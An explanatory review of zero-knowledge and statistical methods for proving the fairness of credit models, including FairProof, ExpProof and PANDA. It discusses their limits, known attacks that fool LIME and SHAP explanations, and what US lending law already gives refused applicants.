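By the time the company sees the test, it can no longer change the model. The auditor can then use ordinary statistics to judge how the model will treat new people. Let t be the largest gap the auditor wants to allow, m a safety margin, and n the number of people in the smaller group of the sample. The auditor passes the model if the measured gap is at most t + 2m. A model whose true gap is above t + 4m will then pass with a probability of no more than

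4e^(−2nm²).

The margins can be uncomfortably wide. Suppose the auditor wants a gap of at most five points and chooses a margin of two points. A model with a measured gap of nine points then passes, and the auditor can be confident only that the true gap is no more than 13 points. Limiting the risk of passing a model with a larger true gap to one in a thousand requires a sample of about 10,400 people from the smaller group. Reducing the margin to one point lowers the measured gap that passes to seven points and the limit on the true gap to nine, but requires about 41,500 people from that group.

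The formula covers the worst case, and a statistician could often do better with the same data, but small samples would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the lender's 600 men and 400 women were a random sample of its future applicants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 5 points in the women's favour to 7 in the men's. The one-point gap in the original certificate is exact for those 1,000 people but only a rough estimate for future applicants.

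An auditor who follows this procedure also needs new records for every audit, because the company has seen the old ones. A lender that updates its model monthly would need a fresh sample each time. To reduce this burden, Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor could either use further cryptography to keep the records hidden during the test or continuously check decisions about actual users, which is close to what OATH does.

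Demographic parity is relatively easy to test on new people, since the auditor only has to know their data and their group. Equalised odds is harder to test, because the auditor must also know who would have repaid. A lender learns this only about the people it approves, so wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to refused applicants, are the hardest to count.

Testing the model on fresh records does not help the woman whose credit file lists someone else's default. If the auditor draws those records from the same credit bureau, some will contain the same kind of mistake, and the model will treat those people as badly as it treated her.

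### Who chooses the measure, the limit, the groups and the data

Someone must decide what counts as fair before any of these proofs can begin. The COMPAS dispute showed that a program can pass one reasonable measure of fairness and fail another, so the choice of measure can determine the result.

The limit matters just as much. Franzese and colleagues illustrate OATH's audit with a limit of 0.15. A lender that approved 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women would meet it. The ratio between those rates is 0.70, below the 0.8 in the federal hiring guidelines, so an employer with the same rates could hold a valid certificate and still have good reason to expect a lawsuit.

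The choice of groups can hide a problem. Suppose 300 of the 400 women in the lender example are under 50, and the program approves 180 of them (60 percent) but only 16 of the 100 older women (16 percent). The total is still 196, so the certificate is still true. The audits that New York City requires for hiring tools could also miss this disparity, because they don't have to cover age.

Researchers make these choices too, often for convenience. OATH and FairZK were tested on the same German credit records, but OATH compared foreign workers with other applicants, while FairZK compared men with women. A bank could honestly report a good result for one comparison without running the other.

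The company chooses the training records in Confidential-PROFITT. In FairZK, the facts about the population come from a public agency or from whoever owns a suitable dataset. OATH lets either the lender or the auditor supply the calibration data, and its later audit covers only people who apply. A lender that advertises only to wealthy women may therefore show equal approval rates in that audit, even though poorer women never see the offer.

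None of the three designs gives applicants a role in choosing the groups or the limit. OATH comes closest, since each applicant's software sends the fingerprint that stops the lender from cheating. But OATH keeps applicants out of the audit itself so that they do not have to stay online or do more work, which also means they have no opportunity to object to those choices.

A legislature or regulator could make these choices in public, where applicants' organisations could argue for a stricter limit or for covering more groups. Bamberger and colleagues proposed a public process of this kind for certifying tax audits. Such a process would give refused applicants a collective say, though a woman whose group the regulator had overlooked would have to wait for the rules to change.

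Once a lender has committed to its model, it can prove many different statements about it. A judge could let an applicant's lawyers choose the groups and the fairness measure, and order the lender to prove the result on records from an independent source. An older woman, for example, could ask for approval rates by age and sex together, and the lender would have to provide them but could keep its model secret. Her lawyers would still need records that include both age and sex and cover enough older women for the result to be meaningful.

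## Proofs given to the individual: FairProof and ExpProof

The woman whose credit file lists someone else's default cannot use her lender's group certificate to contest her refusal. FairProof and ExpProof, both developed by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Stanford, would give her a proof about her own case. She would learn from FairProof how much her details could change without changing the result, and from ExpProof which factors most affected the decision. In both systems, the lender commits to its model before she applies, so the proof also shows that her refusal came from that model.

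### How far her details could change

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, certify individual fairness around one person. If x* is her data and f is the model, her certificate is a number ε for which

if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*).

The distance ‖x − x*‖ leaves out protected features such as sex, so x may be a man or a woman. It measures the other features in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt, and her ε is 0.5. A man who earns $6,000 more (0.3) and owes $4,000 less (0.4) is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 away from her, so the certificate means the lender would have refused him too.

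She would find the number hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on how close she came to approval. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves everyone who earns at least $40,000. A woman who earns $39,800 gets an ε of 0.01, and a woman who earns $20,000 gets an ε of 1, although the lender applied the same rule to both. A low ε is therefore not evidence of discrimination. The definition also does not set a minimum ε that a lender must reach or specify whether a difference in postcode counts towards the distance.

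### Searching for the nearest different result

FairProof works on small ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Such a network divides all possible applicants into regions with flat sides and acts as a linear formula within each region. The lender calculates ε as follows.

1. It sets the protected features to one combination of values, such as "female", and keeps the rest of the applicant's data.
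2. It finds the region that contains her and calculates her distance to each side. If a side lies on the plane a·x = b, the distance is |b − a·x*| / ‖a‖.
3. It goes to the nearest side. If the decision changes there, it records the distance and stops. Otherwise it enters the next region, adds that region's sides to the list and repeats this step.
4. It does the same for every other combination of protected values and reports the smallest distance.

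The formula in step 2 measures her distance to the whole plane, which may be closer to her than the side itself is. This can make ε too low but not too high, and the shortcut makes the proof take much less computation.

The zero-knowledge proof covers only the regions the lender visited in its search. It shows that the search started in the right region, measured the distances correctly, moved only between neighbouring regions, always took the nearest side first and stopped where the decision changes. The applicant learns nothing about the weights except the decision, ε and how many sides the search went through.

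The definition requires the decision to stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes, but the published algorithm doesn't check this. Suppose a lender approves women who earn at least $60,000 and men who earn at least $30,000, and refuses a woman who earns $45,000. It would have approved a man with an identical file, so not even an ε of zero satisfies the definition. The algorithm, however, only measures that she is $15,000 below the women's cut-off and would be $15,000 above the men's. It uses the smaller distance, which here is also $15,000, and gives her an ε of 0.75. That is a better certificate than the woman who earned $39,800 got from a lender that ignored sex.

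The error arises because the algorithm measures the distance to a change of decision separately for each sex and never checks that the two decisions agree. The security proof covers each step of the search but not this check. A lender could fix this by also proving what its model decides when only the applicant's sex changes. That would take one more proof of inference, or, with several protected features, one for each combination of values.

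### FairProof's tests

Yadav and colleagues used public datasets on incomes (Adult), credit card defaults (Credit) and loans (German). The protected feature was sex in the first two and being a foreign worker in the third. Each network had two hidden layers, the layers of neurons between the input and the result. The lender prepares part of the proof once, before launch, and the rest for each applicant.

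| Dataset | Neurons in the hidden layers | Preparation | Proof for each applicant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| German | 2 and 4 | 0.67 min | 1.17 min |
| German | 4 and 2 | 3.61 min | 4.90 min |
| Credit | 2 and 4 | 1.11 min | 2.08 min |
| Credit | 4 and 2 | 2.31 min | 3.52 min |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 1.72 min | 3.94 min |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 1.34 min | 3.94 min |

An applicant could check a proof in seconds.

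The researchers also tested whether ε distinguishes fair models from unfair ones. They trained "fair" models with a penalty on large weights and "unfair" ones without the penalty, then calculated ε for 100 people. *FairProof* reports an average of 9.64 for the fair Credit model and 0.33 for the unfair one. For Adult, the averages were 20.26 and 0.51.

Those differences may overstate the gain in fairness, because the penalty makes a model respond less to everything, including income. Adult has 14 features, 13 of them unprotected, so two people picked at random are typically about √(2 × 13) = 5.1 units apart. A model with an average ε of 20 must therefore give nearly everyone the same answer, and that may be the only reason it treats men and women alike.

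The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so FairProof cannot handle large networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that avoids the search by calculating upper and lower limits on what each neuron can output when the input changes by a chosen amount, and carrying those limits through the network. If the score for "approve" stays below the score for "refuse" everywhere within those limits, no change of that size can reverse the refusal.

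PANDA took just under four minutes to prove such a claim for a network with 2.9 million weights that recognises handwritten digits, and about ten seconds to check the proof. On one of FairProof's networks, which have roughly 100 weights, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof. The timed version left out the features that keep the weights secret, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only modestly to the time. PANDA cannot confirm every true claim, because its limits are sometimes too loose. It proves that small changes to the input don't alter the decision, so a lender would still have to run it for each protected value and compare the decisions.

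### Proving the reasons

The refused woman would probably rather know why the lender turned her down. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to give her an explanation she cannot contest, since she might use an honest one to prove discrimination in court. ExpProof lets the bank prove that it calculated the explanation by an agreed method from the model that made the decision.

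The method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It generates artificial applicants z₁ to zₙ by making random changes to her data, and asks the model to decide each case. It then looks for a simple set of weights w that imitates those decisions, by minimising

Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁.

The number πᵢ gives more influence to artificial applicants who resemble her. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes the unimportant ones towards zero. LIME reports the features with the largest weights, which in her case might be, in order, the default, her debts and her income.

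A bank could manipulate a LIME explanation by rerunning LIME with different random numbers until it got the explanation it wanted. ExpProof prevents this by having the bank commit to one random number before the applicant sends another. The sum of the two determines the artificial applicants that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them. The bank then proves the model's decision on each artificial applicant.

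Finding the best weights inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank finds them outside the proof and then proves a limit on how much better any other weights could be. If that limit is close to zero, the reported weights are close to the best.

LIME works poorly for applicants who are far from approval. If the lender would also refuse all 300 artificial applicants, those refusals don't show which factors matter. A variant called BorderLIME first moves away from the applicant in several directions until the result changes, then explains the model around the nearest point where it changed. That is more useful to someone who wants to know what kept her from getting a loan, but it takes about four times as long.

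| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---:|---:|
| Making a proof, neural network | 1.17 min | 4.85 min |
| Making a proof, random forest | 2.02 min | 8.46 min |
| Checking a proof, neural network | 0.11 s | 0.30 s |
| Checking a proof, random forest | 0.14 s | 0.44 s |

Yadav and colleagues used the same three datasets as for FairProof. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and their random forests combined five or six decision trees. They generated 300 artificial applicants for each explanation and ran the tests on a server with 64 processors. A proof for a neural network was smaller than 20 kilobytes.

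ExpProof judged an explanation by how often its simple formula agreed with the model on 1,000 points near the applicant. This is a reasonable test of how well the formula imitates the model, but a formula that always answers "refuse" would get a perfect score if the model also answered "refuse" at all 1,000 points.

### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

ExpProof stops a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could still build a single model that behaves differently when someone asks for an explanation.

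The best-known way to do this dates from 2020. LIME changes features at random, so its artificial applicants often look odd, such as a 23-year-old with 31 years of work experience. A dishonest bank can build a detector for such applicants into its model. The model then bases its decision on sex when an applicant looks real and on some harmless feature when an applicant looks artificial, so LIME's explanation lists the harmless feature. SHAP, another popular method that divides a prediction among the features that led to it, has the same weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the attack worked against both methods on income and reoffending data with very little loss of accuracy.

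Two other recent papers repeated the attack. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), the doctored models based their decisions only on a protected feature, while the explanations named irrelevant ones. In nine of the ten experiments in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5 percent of explanations. In the tenth, they still named the decoy more often than the sensitive feature. The paper's own method identified the sensitive feature, but the attackers had designed their models to fool LIME and SHAP, so a bank that knew about the new method might find a way around it.

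A bank that used such a model with ExpProof could give every woman it refused a valid proof, because it would have committed to the model, used it for both the decision and the explanation, and followed LIME exactly. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. A bank could get round that proof by doctoring its training data, as it could in a fairness audit.

A direct test would work better here. If the bank had to prove what its model decides when only the applicant's sex changes, the detector would usually classify the altered application as realistic, and the model would apply its real rule. This check, which FairProof lacks, could therefore catch a trick that ExpProof misses. It would not catch a model that infers sex from something else in the file, such as attendance at a women's college.

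### True explanations chosen to hide a factor

Even when a company is honest about its model, one refusal often has many correct explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell a person what change would have got her approved. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation under EU law. In the paper's example, a lender tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would also have been enough.

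One experiment tested whether an auditor could catch a lender that claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code and the random numbers. Nothing looked wrong in the first ten cases, but in the first 100 the auditor could show that eight explanations required more changes than an available alternative. A woman who sees only her own explanation has almost no chance of noticing that the lender avoided another one.

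Detection is even harder if the lender doesn't fix its random numbers. Hinns and colleagues compared explanations that could mention any feature with explanations that could not mention the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, because the search method stops at the first answer it finds. An auditor could therefore easily mistake deliberate selection for chance.

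ExpProof removes much of this freedom. The lender has to use the same settings for everyone and cannot pick the random numbers, but it can still choose favourable settings before the first customer applies. In the tests, LIME reported five features, while the German dataset has 20. If sex ranked sixth, a correct explanation would omit it. A regulator could fix the method and the number of features for all lenders, or require the weight of every protected feature regardless of its rank.

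### What an American lender already owes her

Neither system would correct the woman's credit file, though a correct explanation might name the default as the main reason. To check either proof, she needs the exact data that the model received. Both systems assume that the applicant supplied this data, but a real lender gets much of it from a credit bureau. If the lender had to send her the full record so that she could check the proof, she could find the default there herself, and the record would be more useful to her than the proof.

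In the United States she can already get most of that information. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must give the actual reasons and may not leave out a factor that was a main reason. However, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

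The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons in a points system. A lender may compare her points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she has 10 points for payment history and 20 for debts. People near the pass mark average 25 and 27, so her biggest shortfall is in payment history. All applicants average 22 and 38, so by that measure her biggest shortfall is in debts. If a lender uses many factors but lists only four reasons, it might mention payment history under one method and omit it under the other. The omission would give her less reason to look for a false default.

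The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps her more directly. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must tell her which bureau supplied it and give her any credit score it used. She can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. If she disputes the default, the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days, and must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or the bureau cannot verify it. Neither statute requires the lender to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

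An American notice still depends on the lender's honesty about its own model. The lender could prove that it calculated the reasons in the notice from the committed model by one of the permitted methods. For a points system, this calculation takes only subtraction and ranking, which should require far less computation to prove than the 300 extra decisions for LIME. The woman would know that the lender had not invented a respectable reason, and a judge could confirm this without seeing the model.

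### Whether people can use what they get

A Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012 supports giving people their own data. In the study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. Twenty-six percent found and disputed at least one potentially important error, and about one in five got a report changed. For 13 percent, a credit score changed, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The study had no comparison group without a helper, so it does not show how many people would find the same errors alone. It also did not measure lenders' decisions.

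The evidence on showing people a model is less encouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Participants who saw the model's internal workings were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes than those who saw only its inputs and predictions, apparently because they had too much information to take in. They were not contesting decisions about themselves, though, and a borrower is much more likely to recognise a false default on her own file than an odd price for a stranger's apartment.

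In the cases on automated decisions, some of the best evidence about human appeals comes from reviews that Idaho has since abolished. Those reviews raised most of the home-care budgets that people asked to have reconsidered, but they show little about how a typical refused borrower would fare.

The tests of FairProof, ExpProof and PANDA measured computing time, proof size and how the models behaved. None of them involved refused applicants, so they provide no evidence that a proof helps anyone find an error or get a decision changed. A proof might even harm a borrower if she sees that her explanation is "verified," assumes that the data behind it are correct, and never asks for her file.

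Researchers could test this by giving volunteers realistic loan refusals, some with a planted error in the file, the code or the rule. One group would get an ordinary notice, a second would get the notice with a proof, a third could submit altered inputs, and a fourth could appeal to a person with power to change the result. They could then count how many errors each group found, how many wrong decisions it got reversed, and how many correct decisions it challenged.
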